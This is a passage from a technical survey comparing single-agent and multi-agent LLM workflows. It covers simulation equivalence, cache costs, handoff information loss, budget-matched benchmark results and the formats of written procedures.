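Another theorem, by Tang and colleagues, is about the value of trying each step more than once. It shows that the advantage of several agents over one grows without limit as the task gets longer. Anchan and Sen point out that these agents don't divide the work. Several of them attempt every step independently, a selector picks out a correct answer, and the comparison doesn't account for the extra attempts.

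### One model playing every role

Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking the Value of Multi-Agent Workflow*, examined homogeneous workflows, in which every agent runs on the same base model. They define an agent as a base model, a system prompt and a set of tools. At each step, a routing rule picks the next agent, which reads the history and writes a message. A tool may also run, and the results are added to the history.

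They compare this workflow with a single model that keeps one history. Before each step, the simulator sets the system message to the prompt of whichever agent the workflow would have called. Their proposition is that both versions produce the same probability distribution over complete transcripts, under three conditions:

- A tool has the same effects whenever it receives the same inputs.
- The routing rule depends only on the visible history and the tools' outputs.
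- The model picks its words deterministically, or both versions use the same random numbers.

The proof is by induction. Both versions start from the same task. Suppose their histories have the same distribution up to some step. From any given history, the routing rule picks the same role in both versions, so the same base model receives the same prompt and the same text. Its next message therefore has the same distribution, any tool call returns the same result, and the histories still match one step later. (The third condition is stricter than the result needs. With separate random draws, individual transcripts would differ but their distribution would not.)

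For the dinner, it makes no difference whether a scheduler agent passes its plan to a checker agent or one model receives the scheduler's prompt and then the checker's, because the calls to the model are the same. This equivalence is close to true by definition, but it rules out the idea that setting up separate agents by itself improves plans.

The simulator uses both workflow templates and role prompts, so the proposition is not an argument against either. The proposition also assumes that every agent reads the whole history, whereas the dinner checker was meant to see the schedule without the reasoning behind it. A simulator could leave that reasoning out of the checker's call, but it would then be making separate calls with separate inputs, which is what most people mean by separate agents.

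### Reusing computation on text already read

The proposed advantage of a single conversation is that it requires less computation. For each token it processes, a language model computes two sets of numbers, called keys and values, which it uses to process later tokens. A KV cache stores these numbers so that the model doesn't have to recompute them for every new token.

Xu and colleagues apply this to a whole workflow. Let Lₜ be the length of the text that the agent at step t must read, ΔLₜ the part added since the previous step, and gₜ the cost of writing the reply. The costs are then proportional to:

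- Separate agents: the sum of Lₜ + gₜ over all steps
- One conversation: the sum of ΔLₜ + gₜ over all steps

If each of five steps adds 1,000 tokens and a separate agent handles each step after reading everything so far, the agents process 1,000 + 2,000 + 3,000 + 4,000 + 5,000 = 15,000 input tokens in total, compared with 5,000 for a single conversation.

The first formula assumes that separate agents share no cache. In practice, serving software can often reuse a cache between calls that begin with identical text, so a team of agents could recover part of the saving by putting the shared material at the start of each call.

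A deeper problem is that it is hard to simulate the roles exactly and still save computation by reusing the cache. The keys and values for a token depend on all the text before it, so replacing the system message, which normally comes at the start, makes the cache useless for everything that follows. The simulator in the proof replaces the system message at every step.

The simulator in the experiments instead appends each new role's prompt to the end of the conversation as a user message and keeps everything before it. This preserves the cache, but the checker's context now includes the scheduler's instructions and reasoning as well as its own prompt. The proof doesn't cover this version, so experiments are needed to determine whether it performs as well as separate agents.

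### One conversation against separate agents

Xu and colleagues tested workflows from two automatic design methods. In AFlow, the older method, a strong model proposes changes to a workflow and tracks which ones score well on sample problems. OneFlow, their own method, adds a second model that reviews each proposal for cost, and it tends to produce fewer agents with longer prompts. Claude 4 Sonnet designed the workflows over 20 rounds, and GPT-4o mini then played all the roles. The scores below are averages of three runs, on a 0 to 100 scale.

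| Benchmark | AFlow, separate agents | AFlow, one conversation | OneFlow, separate agents | OneFlow, one conversation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HumanEval (code) | 90.1 | 91.1 | 91.6 | 92.1 |
| MBPP (code) | 78.8 | 78.8 | 81.1 | 81.4 |
| GSM8K (mathematics) | 93.6 | 92.9 | 93.0 | 93.3 |
| MATH (mathematics) | 55.6 | 53.8 | 53.4 | 54.1 |
| HotpotQA (questions) | 72.1 | 68.4 | 73.5 | 73.5 |
| DROP (questions) | 83.1 | 81.1 | 81.1 | 81.7 |

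When run in a single conversation, OneFlow's workflows gained 0.4 points on average, while AFlow's lost 1.2 points on average and got worse on four of the six benchmarks. AFlow's largest loss was on HotpotQA, where questions require facts from several documents. That loss is too large to be variation between runs, since the standard deviations were 0.2 and 0.1. AFlow's single-conversation score of 68.4 was also below the 71.1 that GPT-4o mini scored when asked the question directly.

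The paper's summary, that one agent "matches or slightly exceeds" the separate agents, therefore fits OneFlow much better than AFlow. Merging may hurt smaller workflows less. On HotpotQA, OneFlow's score and cost were the same with one agent as with separate agents, which would be expected if the search had settled on a single agent. Xu and colleagues attribute OneFlow's small gains to the shared cache, which they think gives the model more context. But a cache only saves computation, so any such benefit must come from the longer history.

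None of these six benchmarks is a planning task. The paper's seventh benchmark, TravelPlanner, is a set of trip-planning problems that require tools, and it was also run in both versions. For both AFlow and OneFlow, one conversation matched the success rate of the separate agents on TravelPlanner at a lower cost. An additional set of shopping questions has no single-conversation run. The TravelPlanner result is the most relevant to planning, but it comes from one small model on one collection of trips.

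The cost savings for GPT-4o mini are simulated. The model runs on OpenAI's servers, so the researchers couldn't control its cache. Instead, they counted each message in the finished conversation once, which assumes that reprocessing earlier messages is free. Counted this way, the total cost over the six benchmarks fell from $6.28 to $4.09 for AFlow and from $2.14 to $1.71 for OneFlow. The choice of workflow saved more, since OneFlow with separate agents already cost about a third as much as AFlow.

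For Qwen-3 8B, which they ran themselves on HumanEval, Xu and colleagues measured speed directly:

| | AFlow, separate calls | AFlow, one conversation | OneFlow, separate calls | OneFlow, one conversation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Problems solved | 86.8% | 90.5% | 87.0% | 87.4% |
| Seconds per problem | 54.98 | 53.53 | 4.31 | 4.83 |
| Problems per second | 0.17 | 0.18 | 2.47 | 1.70 |
| Input tokens | 2,302 | 3,269 | 920 | 1,288 |

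The time per problem hardly changed. Using a single conversation gave the model about 40% more input, but the cache roughly offset this. OneFlow's throughput fell by nearly a third. The measurements support the claim that a single conversation can match separate agents on this task, but they don't show the large saving in the cost formula.

### What a handoff loses

Multi-agent systems often pass on a message or a summary instead of the full history, and information theory limits what the next agent can do with it. Tran and Kiela (2026), in *Single-Agent LLMs Outperform Multi-Agent Systems on Multi-Hop Reasoning*, let Y be the right answer, C the full context and M a message written from C. The data processing inequality then gives

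I(Y; C) ≥ I(Y; M)

where I measures how much one quantity reveals about another. The reason is simple. Anyone who has C could write the message M for themselves and then do whatever its recipient would have done, so having C can never be a disadvantage to an ideal reasoner.

Ao, Gao and Simchi-Levi (2026), in *On the Reliability Limits of LLM-Based Multi-Agent Planning*, prove a more general version. They model a team as a loop-free network of decision makers. Some information reaches every member, and some, such as a tool's output, reaches only one. However the members communicate, the team can't do better than one ideal decision maker who receives all the outside information the team receives.

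The loss from a handoff can also be calculated exactly. If the final decision maker reports probabilities and a logarithmic rule scores them, the loss from passing on M instead of the full record H is I(Y; H | M), the additional information H gives about the answer Y once M is known. For example, if a summary of the dinner leaves it equally likely that Michael or Sarah should fetch Grandmother, but the full record shows which of them should, the summary has lost one bit. The losses at each handoff add up along a chain of agents.

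These theorems limit what an ideal reasoner can achieve, and real models perform well below that limit. The description of the dinner already determines which schedules are feasible, so an ideal reasoner would need no drafts or checks. The same inequality implies that a model's step-by-step reasoning adds no information about the answer, yet such reasoning often improves the answer. A checker that rereads the same description may also bring a real model closer to the limit, though it can't raise the limit itself.

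*PACE* (2026) gives two conditions under which the bound holds in practice. Both designs must use the same total number of reasoning tokens, and the single agent must not get worse as its context grows. Tran and Kiela tested what happens when the second condition fails, by damaging the text that Qwen3-30B received with multi-step questions. The single agent did better when they masked or replaced 30% of the tokens, but a sequence of agents did better at 70%. Adding irrelevant sentences didn't reverse the single agent's lead, so a noisy context isn't always a reason to split the work.

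Handoffs can greatly reduce accuracy in practice. Ao and colleagues gave GPT-4.1 mini 200 multiple-choice questions with four options each. The model answered 90.7% correctly on its own, but when it had to pass the question along a relay, accuracy fell to 41.2% with two agents, 43.5% with three and 22.5% with five. The five-agent result is below the 25% expected from guessing, so these relays were far worse than a sensible design would be. Accuracy with three agents was 75.2% when they passed on probabilities for the options, which shows that the form of the message greatly affects the result.

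In *Agents Cannot Hand Over What They Have Not Yet Understood*, Liu (2026) measured the loss in more natural handoffs, using 56 small text games with hidden rules. An agent that knew nothing failed, while one that received the rules in 300 characters or fewer nearly always succeeded. Liu then compared one agent that played eight rounds of a game and kept its full history with eight agents that played one round each and passed on a note of at most 300 characters.

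All six models learned less in the chain than as a single agent. Between 19% and 48% of what a model gained from its full history was lost in the notes, and a chain of eight agents ended up about where the single agent had been after four rounds. When each new agent received the complete record, the chain did as well as the single agent, so the change of agent did not cause the loss. The simulation proposition would predict this result.

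Most of the loss came from writing summaries of summaries. When Liu let the writer of each note read the records of all earlier rounds, the two stronger of three models examined in detail recovered 70% to 82% of the loss, even though the next player still received only 300 characters. Results changed little when Liu told the writer to record evidence or to keep a structured list of what it had confirmed and ruled out. Workflow templates that rely on standard handoff documents may have the same problem, because a fixed format can't preserve a fact that no single writer had enough of the record to work out.

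### When a fresh start is worth the loss

A handoff also has a benefit, because the next agent starts with less to read. Anchan and Sen weigh this benefit against the information lost in the handoff. In their model, each step is more likely to fail as the context grows. A new agent that starts from a short summary avoids this growing risk but incurs a fixed penalty for whatever the summary lost. If performance doesn't decline with context length, using one agent is always at least as good as splitting the task. If it does decline, splitting can be better once the task is long enough.

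They measure cost as the negative logarithm of the success probability, so that a cost of 0.02 means roughly a 2% loss. Suppose the cost of a step rises by λ for every token of context, each step adds k tokens, a summary is s tokens long and a handoff costs h. A new agent for every step then beats a single agent when the number of steps exceeds

2(h + λs) / (λk)

With h = 0.02, λ = 0.000005, k = 400 and s = 300, the threshold is 21.5 steps. For long tasks, the best division gives each agent about √(2h/(λk)) steps, which is between four and five here, rather than one.

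Anchan and Sen tried this on the bookkeeping task with gpt-oss-20b, a small open model. Its error rate per transaction rose from 2.7% when the context was under 2,000 tokens to 71% above 36,000. The split system gave each agent five transactions and had it write a note for the next one. From separate measurements of the error curve and the handoff cost, the researchers predicted that splitting would start to win at about ten transactions. All their tests were beyond that point:

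| Transactions | Final balance correct, one agent | Final balance correct, split among agents |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 49% | 64% |
| 50 | 4% | 18% |
| 100 | 0% | 10% |

Splitting helped at every length, though the split system still failed nine times out of ten on the longest task. At 20 transactions, it wrote about twice as much text as the single agent, mainly because of the notes. At 100 transactions, the two wrote the same amount, and the split system read only a tenth as much as the single agent.

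This is good evidence for starting afresh on long tasks, but it isn't evidence for specialised roles, since every agent had the same job. A single agent that regularly replaced its history with a note would count as the same system in the model.

Another experiment in the paper suggests that long contexts harm instruction-following more than arithmetic. Anchan and Sen placed up to 63,000 tokens of irrelevant text between an instruction about the answer's format and an arithmetic problem. The share of wrong numbers stayed at about 5%, but the share of replies without the requested answer line rose from zero to 25.5%. This resembles the "constraint drift" that seems to affect travel planners, where a budget given at the start of the conversation loses its influence. Anchan and Sen expect that repeating the constraint next to the question would work as a remedy without a second agent, but they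 did not test this.

### What separate agents can add

For separate agents to add something that one well-managed conversation cannot, they need different base models, parallel work, different information or outside checks.

The simulation proposition doesn't apply to a team whose agents use different base models, and such a team can't share a KV cache. In a small trial, Xu and colleagues had AFlow design workflows that combined GPT-4o mini with Claude 3.5 Haiku. The mixed teams beat the best single-model result on only two of six benchmarks, by 0.1 and 0.4 points, and tied on a third. The researchers note that nobody tuned these workflows by hand, so better combinations may exist.

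Parallel work can save time even if the plan is no better. Hu (2026), in *From Agent Loops to Structured Graphs*, describes an ordinary agent as a scheduler that never has more than one task ready to run. In a bug-fixing example, such an agent needs eleven turns, while a graph of steps needs six rounds because independent searches and edits run in parallel. Hu also proves that, under stated assumptions, a run with a fixed graph and limited retries must end. The paper is a design proposal without experiments, and the time saving depends on a planner that correctly identifies which steps are independent.

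Roles have a firmer theoretical basis when agents have different information. A later version of the paper by Ao and colleagues considers specialists who each inspect one private record and can send only a very short report to a coordinator. The coordinator can then read full records, with a penalty for doing so. Even if the specialists are identical, giving them different instructions can be best, so that some name a usable resource and others report only whether they have one. These roles reduce the further reading needed because they determine which facts reach the coordinator in the short reports. In one case with 128 tasks, the best mixture of instructions required 24.1 further readings on average, compared with 32.0 under the better of the two uniform instructions.

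Outside checks can raise the limit on what a team can achieve, because they bring in facts the team didn't have. Ao and colleagues report that access to a lookup tool raised GPT-4.1 mini's accuracy from 24.3% to 82.7% on 200 questions about an invented body of knowledge. More information doesn't always help a real model, though. On the ordinary multiple-choice questions, adding Wikipedia lowered its accuracy from 90.7% to 87.2%. A single agent can often use the same tools, and in those cases the gain comes from the tool rather than the role that calls it.

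The later version also includes a small planning test that separates the effect of adding a second reviewer from the effect of adding a second source of facts. A planner proposed assignments for eight service problems from short reports and got five right. A fresh reviewer with the same reports also got five right. The researchers calculated that both had made the best decisions the reports allowed. A reviewer who could open the full records got all eight right, after reading an average of 2.25 more records per problem.

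## Comparisons with the model and budget held fixed

A team of agents usually reads and writes more text than one agent on the same task, and extra text can improve results even without roles. Suppose a model answers yes-or-no questions correctly 60% of the time. Three independent copies that take a majority vote will be right 0.6³ + 3 × 0.6² × 0.4 = 64.8% of the time, with no roles, template or messages between them. A fair control is therefore a single agent with the same base model, tools and amount of computation, though equal computation has been the hardest of these to arrange.

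### One agent against four kinds of team

Kim, Gu and colleagues (2025), in *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems*, compared a single agent with four kinds of team. The 2026 version of the paper covers 260 combinations of model, benchmark and design, with the same task prompts and tools throughout. The teams were:

- Independent: three agents work separately, and a final step joins their outputs without comparing them.
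- Centralized: an orchestrator hands out work to three agents and checks what comes back, for up to five rounds.
- Decentralized: three agents debate for three rounds.
- Hybrid: an orchestrator directs the agents, which can also send each other a limited number of messages.

The models came from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic. The strongest in the main experiment were GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4.5, and newer models have since replaced all three. The table gives success rates averaged across models, including the rate for the best of the four teams on each benchmark.

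| Benchmark | Single agent | Best team | Design of the best team |
|---|---|---|---|
| Finance Agent (analysts' questions) | 0.349 | 0.631 | Centralized |
| BrowseComp-Plus (web research) | 0.318 | 0.347 | Decentralized |
| WorkBench (office tasks) | 0.629 | 0.664 | Decentralized |
| Terminal-Bench (command-line tasks) | 0.344 | 0.350 | Independent |
| SWE-bench Verified (software repairs) | 0.522 | 0.511 | Hybrid |
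| PlanCraft (planning) | 0.568 | 0.346 | Hybrid |

Choosing the best of four team designs after seeing the results biases the comparison in the teams' favor. Even with this advantage, the teams had a large lead on only one benchmark. The average relative change across all teams and benchmarks was −0.3%, because the gains in finance roughly canceled the losses elsewhere.

### A three-step task split among three agents

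PlanCraft is the benchmark closest to planning in the exact sense. It uses the crafting system of the game Minecraft, in which the agent starts with an inventory and has to find the sequence of moves that produces a given item. All four teams did much worse than the single agent:

| Design | Share of items crafted |
|---|---|
| Single agent | 0.568 |
| Hybrid | 0.346 |
| Decentralized | 0.332 |
| Centralized | 0.282 |
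| Independent | 0.170 |

Each model attempted 100 tasks with each design, so chance can't explain gaps this large.

Kim and colleagues illustrate the problem with the task of crafting a wall from diorite, a type of stone. A single agent needs three turns to look up the recipe, place six blocks of diorite in the crafting grid in a two-by-three pattern, and craft the wall. The centralized team split the task into three jobs. One agent researched the recipe, although a lookup is instantaneous. Another checked the inventory, which every agent could already see. The third did the crafting, the only job the task required. The team then had to exchange messages to coordinate work that one agent could have finished in the meantime.

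The example shows one poor division of labor, but it's less clear that every division would fail. Each move in crafting depends on the state left by the previous one, so agents can do little in parallel. A template listing the three steps for one agent would avoid the extra messages, but the experiment compared ways for agents to communicate and didn't include such a template. Kim and colleagues also used the same prompts across designs and didn't tune them for each model, so a team with carefully written roles might lose by less.

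### The finance gain, and how equal the budgets were

Finance Agent consists of 50 questions that each typically take an expert 15 to 30 minutes. The centralized team raised the success rate from 0.349 to 0.631. The work divides naturally among agents. In one example, one agent read news and regulatory information, another searched company filings, a third looked at the effects on operations, and the orchestrator combined their findings. The single agent searched one source after another and stopped before covering enough of them.

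Most of this gain didn't require an orchestrator. The independent team improved on the single agent by 57%, which puts its success rate at about 0.55. Its gain was roughly 70% of the centralized team's, although its three agents never communicated and nobody compared their outputs. Broader searching may therefore explain more of the result than coordination.

A single agent might have searched more broadly with more turns. Kim and colleagues write in one place that they matched the maximum number of iterations and in others that they matched total tokens, but their own figures are hard to reconcile with either claim. The single agent could use at most ten iterations. The three agents working under an orchestrator had three iterations each in each of five rounds, so they could use 45, not counting the orchestrator's own. The debating team could use 27. The single agent took 7.2 turns on average,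 compared with 11.4 for the independent team, 26.1 for the decentralized team, 27.7 for the centralized team and 44.3 for the hybrid team.

The single agent and the centralized team had almost the same overall success rate, 46.6% and 46.3%, but the paper gives their success per 1,000 tokens as 67.7 and 21.5. This implies that the team used about three times as many tokens.

This mismatch strengthens the PlanCraft result, since the teams lost despite taking more turns, but it weakens the finance result. The finance comparison had no control in which a single agent was given 45 iterations, so it is unknown how much of the gap that agent would have closed.

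### The 45% threshold and the error measures

Kim and colleagues also fitted a regression to predict success from the model, the task and the design. It produced a widely applicable-looking rule, that adding agents stops helping once a single agent succeeds about 45% of the time. The rule comes from two coefficients. If P is the single agent's score, measured in standard deviations from the mean, the predicted benefit of more agents is proportional to

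0.040 − 0.236P

This is zero at P = 0.17, which corresponds to a success rate of about 45%. The idea behind it is plausible, since a team has less room to improve on an agent that already does well but still has the overhead of coordination.

The exact threshold is highly uncertain. The 95% confidence interval for the first coefficient runs from −0.074 to 0.155, which alone could put the threshold anywhere from 0.31 standard deviations below the mean to 0.66 above it. The second coefficient is significant in the basic analysis (p = 0.004), but not after correcting for the 260 results coming from only six benchmarks (p = 0.105). Kim and colleagues nevertheless call saturation their most robust finding, based on a different coefficient, the one for the single agent's score by itself, which remains significant after the correction. But that coefficient is positive, and it shows only that teams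 tend to do well on the tasks that single agents do well on. Better evidence for saturation comes from one related term that also remains significant, which suggests that designs with more coordination errors do worse where the single agent is strong.

Some benchmark averages don't fit the rule. On WorkBench, the single agent scored well above 45%, but the debating team still did better. On Terminal-Bench, the single agent scored below 45%, but the centralized team did 19% worse.

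SWE-bench Verified and Terminal-Bench also had only 20 tasks per configuration, so a typical confidence interval extends about 20 percentage points either way. On SWE-bench, GPT-5 nano solved one of 20 tasks alone and five to seven in teams. Some of that improvement may be real, but any team will look helpful if the single agent's score was low by chance, and harmful if it was high by chance. This effect, called regression to the mean, would produce an apparent threshold even if none existed.

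The regression explains only about 37% of the variance in success on held-out data (R² = 0.373). A simpler version that uses only the language model's general ability, the number of tools and the number of agents reaches 0.360, so the detailed measures of coordination add almost nothing. The full regression correctly predicted the best design for 87% of held-out configurations from the same benchmarks. But when Kim and colleagues applied it to three newer language models on the web research benchmark, it predicted that the hybrid team would be best for each model and was wrong all three times.

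The paper reports "error amplification" of 17.2 for independent teams, 7.8 for decentralized, 5.1 for hybrid and 4.4 for centralized. These figures are estimates, based on the text of the runs, of the extra work that coordination failures cause. They can't be ratios of failure rates, because the single agent fails on 53% of tasks and no team could fail seventeen times as often. Kim and colleagues define a second measure as the team's failure rate divided by the single agent's, and this was only about 1.1 to 1.3. For the independent team, the overall success rates imply a ratio of 0.630 / 0.534, or about 1.2. The ranking of the designs by error amplification may still be informative, since an orchestrator can catch mistakes that a step that only joins outputs would pass on.

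### Six published workflows on the same model

Unlike Kim and colleagues, who built their teams for the experiment, Fu, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *Do More Agents Help?*, rebuilt six published multi-agent workflows in a common framework, BenchAgent. They compared each with a single controller on 3,302 tasks from ten benchmarks of mathematics, reasoning, reading, coding and instruction-following. Every agent ran on GPT-4.1, and each system attempted the full set three times.

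| System | How it works | Accuracy | Difference in points | Tokens relative to single controller |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EvoAgent | Generates variants of a prompt and merges their answers | 79.70% | +3.05 | 1.27 |
| Single controller | One agent with tools | 76.65% | | 1.00 |
| ChatEval | Three "experts" discuss for two rounds | 74.94% | −1.71 | 4.34 |
| LLM-Debate | Two identical agents debate for three rounds | 74.69% | −1.96 | 1.39 |
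| Jarvis | A controller plans, delegates and combines | 69.32% | −7.33 | 0.36 |
| CAMEL | One agent instructs and another carries out | 68.59% | −8.06 | 0.33 |
| AutoGen | One agent answers and a critic reviews | 67.89% | −8.76 | 0.49 |

EvoAgent beat the single controller in all three runs, and the other five workflows lost to it in all three. But the three that lost by the most used less than half as many tokens as the controller, so the comparison doesn't show how they would do with equal computation. ChatEval and LLM-Debate are clearer failures, because they used more tokens than the controller and still did worse.

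BBH, a set of reasoning puzzles, accounts for 65 of EvoAgent's roughly 101 additional correct answers. Accuracy rose from 78.3% to 94.6% on BBH and by about 1.2 points on the other nine benchmarks together. Extra computation can't explain the BBH result, since EvoAgent used a third fewer tokens there than the single controller. On a set of hard mathematics problems, it used three times as many tokens and scored almost five points lower.

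It is unclear whether EvoAgent counts as evidence for roles. It starts with three prompts, one each for a mathematician, a logician and a problem-solver, and creates new prompts by combining and altering these. It then merges several answers to the same question, so the agents don't divide a task into parts. Sampling a single prompt several times might give some of the same benefit, but the experiment doesn't include that comparison.

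Averages also hide large effects on individual benchmarks. ChatEval gained 22.25 points on IFEval, which tests whether a reply follows explicit instructions, but scored only 4.4% on the AIME mathematics competition, where the single controller scored 48.9%. LLM-Debate gained 9.67 points on the HumanEval programming problems but lost 21 on AIME. AIME has only 30 problems, but the difference between the single controller's roughly 15 correct answers and ChatEval's one or two is too large to dismiss.

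The order changed again on GAIA, a set of 165 questions that require web searches, files and several steps of work. Jarvis, which had lost more than seven points on the main set, answered 77 correctly, compared with 62 for the single controller, and used 28% fewer tokens. EvoAgent answered 60. Jarvis has the most conventional workflow template of the six, with separate stages for planning, choosing a model for each subtask, execution and response, so it makes sense that tasks with several stages would suit it. But this was a single run, and if the two sets of answers were independent samples, the difference would be only about 1.7 standard errors. When Fu and colleagues repeated the test with Qwen3-32B as the base model, all six workflows did worse than the controller, which answered 51 questions correctly, compared with 43 for Jarvis.

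A seventh system, a Claude Code team with a planner, a solver, a verifier and a writer, did much better on GAIA. It also ran on GPT-4.1, and it answered 110 questions correctly using about 53,000 tokens per question, compared with 460,000 for the controller. The team used different software with different limits, so Fu and colleagues treat it as a separate case study. A comparison with a single agent running in Claude Code would have shown how much the team itself contributed.

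Discussion between agents can make answers worse. Fu and colleagues compared the "Math Expert's" first answer with the final output for 371 grade-school mathematics problems in one run of ChatEval. After the discussion, 36 right answers had become wrong and only 6 wrong answers had become right, so accuracy fell from 94% (350 problems) to 86%. In one problem, someone has three apples, five bananas and six oranges and eats two pieces of fruit. The first answer and the last recorded answer from any role were both 12, which is correct, but the final output was 10. None of the recorded answers explains the change, so the error probably arose when the system combined or extracted them. A program that compared the final output with the agents' answers could have caught it.

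### What counts as an equal budget

Kim et al. and Fu et al. both describe controlled comparisons, but they controlled different things. Fu et al. limited each call to the single controller to 15 steps, plus 10 for a search helper, but a workflow could call the controller as often as its design required. They report the resulting token use as an outcome and don't claim that it was equal.

Tran and Kiela, whose information-theoretic argument favors a single agent, came closer to equal computation. They set one limit on the tokens that each system could use for reasoning, and a team had to share it among its members. The limit excludes prompts and final answers. They tested five kinds of team on questions that require facts from several sources, using four models and limits from 100 to 10,000 tokens. These are average accuracies for the single agent and three of the teams:

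| Limit on reasoning tokens | Single agent | Sequence of workers | Debate | Four roles in parallel |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.290 | 0.364 | 0.370 | 0.363 |
| 1,000 | 0.418 | 0.379 | 0.388 | 0.381 |
| 10,000 | 0.426 | 0.387 | 0.420 | 0.423 |

The single agent was clearly ahead at 1,000 tokens. At 10,000, it performed as well as the debaters and the team of specialized roles (two solvers, a fact extractor and a skeptic). The teams' advantage at 100 tokens is weak evidence about collaboration, because the limit was too low for any system to reason usefully.

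Even here the systems used different numbers of tokens, because the limit only set a maximum. With a limit of 1,000, Gemini 2.5 Flash used about 220 to 290 tokens on its own, depending on the group of questions, and about twice as many when it ran as a sequence of workers. Tran and Kiela warn that the token counts for Gemini are approximate. Since the sequence used more, the mismatch doesn't weaken the case for the single agent. On the harder of their two question sets, the single agent correctly answered 124 questions that the sequence got wrong, and the sequence correctly answered 72 that the single agent got wrong. In 23 of those 124 cases, the workers had written the correct answer somewhere in their reasoning but then failed to give it, much as ChatEval did with the fruit.

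*Right-Sizing LLM-Agent Decomposition in VAT Determination* (2026), which concerns the treatment of sales under value-added tax, uses a stricter protocol. The experimenters choose the team for the main comparison before they see any results. They then adjust the single agent on a separate set of cases until its token use is within 10% of the team's. If the two differ by more than that on the 40 test cases, they report the difference and don't adjust again. This prevents them from choosing whichever budget gives the answer they prefer. However, the single agent's extra tokens go to a longer role description, worked examples and space for intermediate notes, so it gets better instructions as well as more computation.

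The amount of text an agent can hold in context is also a kind of budget. *OrchBench* (2026) evaluates plans for dividing work by simulating their execution. With a limit of 16,000 tokens per agent, teams had an average quality score of 0.725, compared with 0.423 for the single agent. With a limit of 128,000, teams scored 0.859 and the single agent 0.852. The teams' advantage in quality came almost entirely from having more total context, although they were still much faster at the higher limit. These results depend on the simulation's assumptions, but they show why a comparison with equal total tokens can still favor a team if the single agent's context is too small for the task.

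The best definition of budget depends on the purpose, such as dollars for someone paying for the system or time for someone waiting for a plan. Total tokens are a better control than iterations for testing whether roles help, because one iteration can be a short message or a long chain of reasoning.

### Teams that won at equal cost

Some teams have beaten a single agent with the same budget. In *SwarmBench*, Gao, Jin and colleagues (2026) tested teams in which a main agent creates helpers as it needs them. On each of four tasks, they let a single agent, Claude Haiku 4.5, keep revising its work until it had spent the team's average cost in dollars. The team still did better on three of the four. On the task of writing a long survey of several papers, the single agent ordinarily scored 26.19 and the team scored 40.50. The larger budget raised the single agent's score to 31.25, which closed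 about 35% of the gap.

*Decoupled Multi-Agent Orchestration* (2026) reports a similar result with the budget measured in tokens. A small model, Gemma 4 12B, scored 39.2 with one attempt and 42.4 after three rounds of revision, which used about 14,000 tokens in total. A team with a specially trained planner scored 51.5 using a similar number of tokens. The extra computation spent on revision closed about a quarter of the gap between the single attempt and the team.

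These results are evidence that a good team's advantage can come from more than extra tokens, but neither comparison held the base model fixed. The helpers in *SwarmBench* came from a pool of six models, and the trained planner also chose its workers from a pool, so both teams could use one model's strengths where another was weak. The planner's training may matter too, because with a frontier model in its place, that system scored only 36.6, below the single agent.

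In *Same Context, Different Agents*, Sourati, Liu and colleagues (2026) compared a single agent with a team of agents using the same model. They tested seven models, including some released in autumn 2026, on 1,514 tasks that involve finding and combining data from files, databases, documents and the web. The single agent and the team had the same tools and the same limits of 300 steps and 600 model calls. In the team, a planner without tools divided the question among specialists, and a verifier accepted each result or sent it back.

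The effect depended on how a model behaved when it worked alone. GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.4 often answered without looking at the data, and GPT-5.5 did so on 54% of tasks. For these two models, the agent team raised accuracy by an average of 22.8 points, at four times the cost in dollars. Gemini 2.5 Flash started from about the same accuracy as GPT-5.5, but it did look at the data, and it gained less than one point. The benefit seems to come from getting models to look at the data when they otherwise would not.

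Sourati and colleagues then checked whether the larger budget could explain GPT-5.5's improvement. They required a single agent either to use a tool before answering or to make as many calls as the team. This closed at most 37% of the gap. The agent typically ran one action and then repeated its earlier answer. This is the most convincing of the favorable results because the base model and tools were the same and the number of calls didn't account for most of the gain. The team added a planner that required evidence and specialists that had to supply it. A single agent with the same kind of check might improve as well.

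The same team lowered the scores of the strongest models, Claude Opus 5.5, Claude Sonnet 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra, by an average of 5 points and raised their cost by a factor of 1.7. These models already examined the data on almost every task without the team. The losses were largest, at 6 to 12 points, on tasks that combined a database with documents and web searches, even though the team usually reached every source it needed.

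The verifier was part of the problem, because it approved 87% of these models' wrong answers and sometimes rejected good evidence with Astra. One question asked whether any metropolitan area had more reports of identity theft than of fraud. Astra answered correctly on its own in four calls. When it worked in the team, the verifier rejected a table labeled "Fraud and Other" as a substitute for fraud, and after 41 calls the system reported that the answer couldn't be determined.

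Sourati and colleagues also looked at the benchmarks' process scores, which measure how many of the expected steps a system carries out. With the three strongest models, the agent team raised these scores by 11 points but lowered accuracy. A developer who chose a system by its process score would therefore have picked the less accurate one.

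## Experiments on the written procedure and on the role description

The agent team that helped GPT-5.5 and held back GPT-6 Astra gave each model both a procedure and a set of roles, so its results can't show which of the two mattered. Other experiments come closer to varying one at a time. Some compare an agent that has a written procedure with the same agent without one, and others change only the sentence that assigns the model a role.

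### The same procedure as text, code and flowchart

*FlowBench* (Xiao, Ma and colleagues, 2024) tested agents with and without a written procedure, and compared three formats for the procedure. Its 51 scenarios cover work such as customer service, logistics and office automation. In one, an apartment manager handles apartment searches and questions about bills. The researchers gathered the steps for each scenario from sources such as the how-to site WikiHow, wrote them up as a text document and had annotators check it. GPT-4 then converted the document into Python-style pseudo-code and into a flowchart, written in a notation that lists states and the conditions for moving between them. In the control condition, the agent had its tools and their descriptions but no procedure.

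The agent then held a whole conversation with a user played by GPT-4, and GPT-4 Turbo judged whether it had met all the user's goals. These are the success rates when the agent knew which scenario it was in:

| Model | No procedure | Text | Code | Flowchart |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 35.1% | 41.7% | 43.2% | 42.7% |
| GPT-4 Turbo | 31.9% | 41.5% | 37.8% | 40.6% |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 29.8% | 37.0% | 31.3% | 34.9% |

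Every procedure format raised every model's score, by 6.7 points on average. In a harder version, the agent received the procedures for all the scenarios in its job and had to work out which one applied. The procedures again helped in all nine comparisons, but the average gain fell to 4.8 points. These models are now old, and even with a procedure they failed more than half the time.

Xiao and colleagues recommend flowcharts as the best compromise between performance and ease of editing. Their evidence comes mainly from a second test, in which the agent saw a correct conversation up to some point and had to choose the next action. With a flowchart, the models scored about six points higher on tool use than with the next-best format. In whole conversations, this lead shrank to three points for GPT-4 Turbo and one for GPT-4o, and disappeared for GPT-3.5 Turbo. A flowchart may make it easy for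 the agent to find the current step when everything so far has gone right, but help less once the agent has made mistakes.

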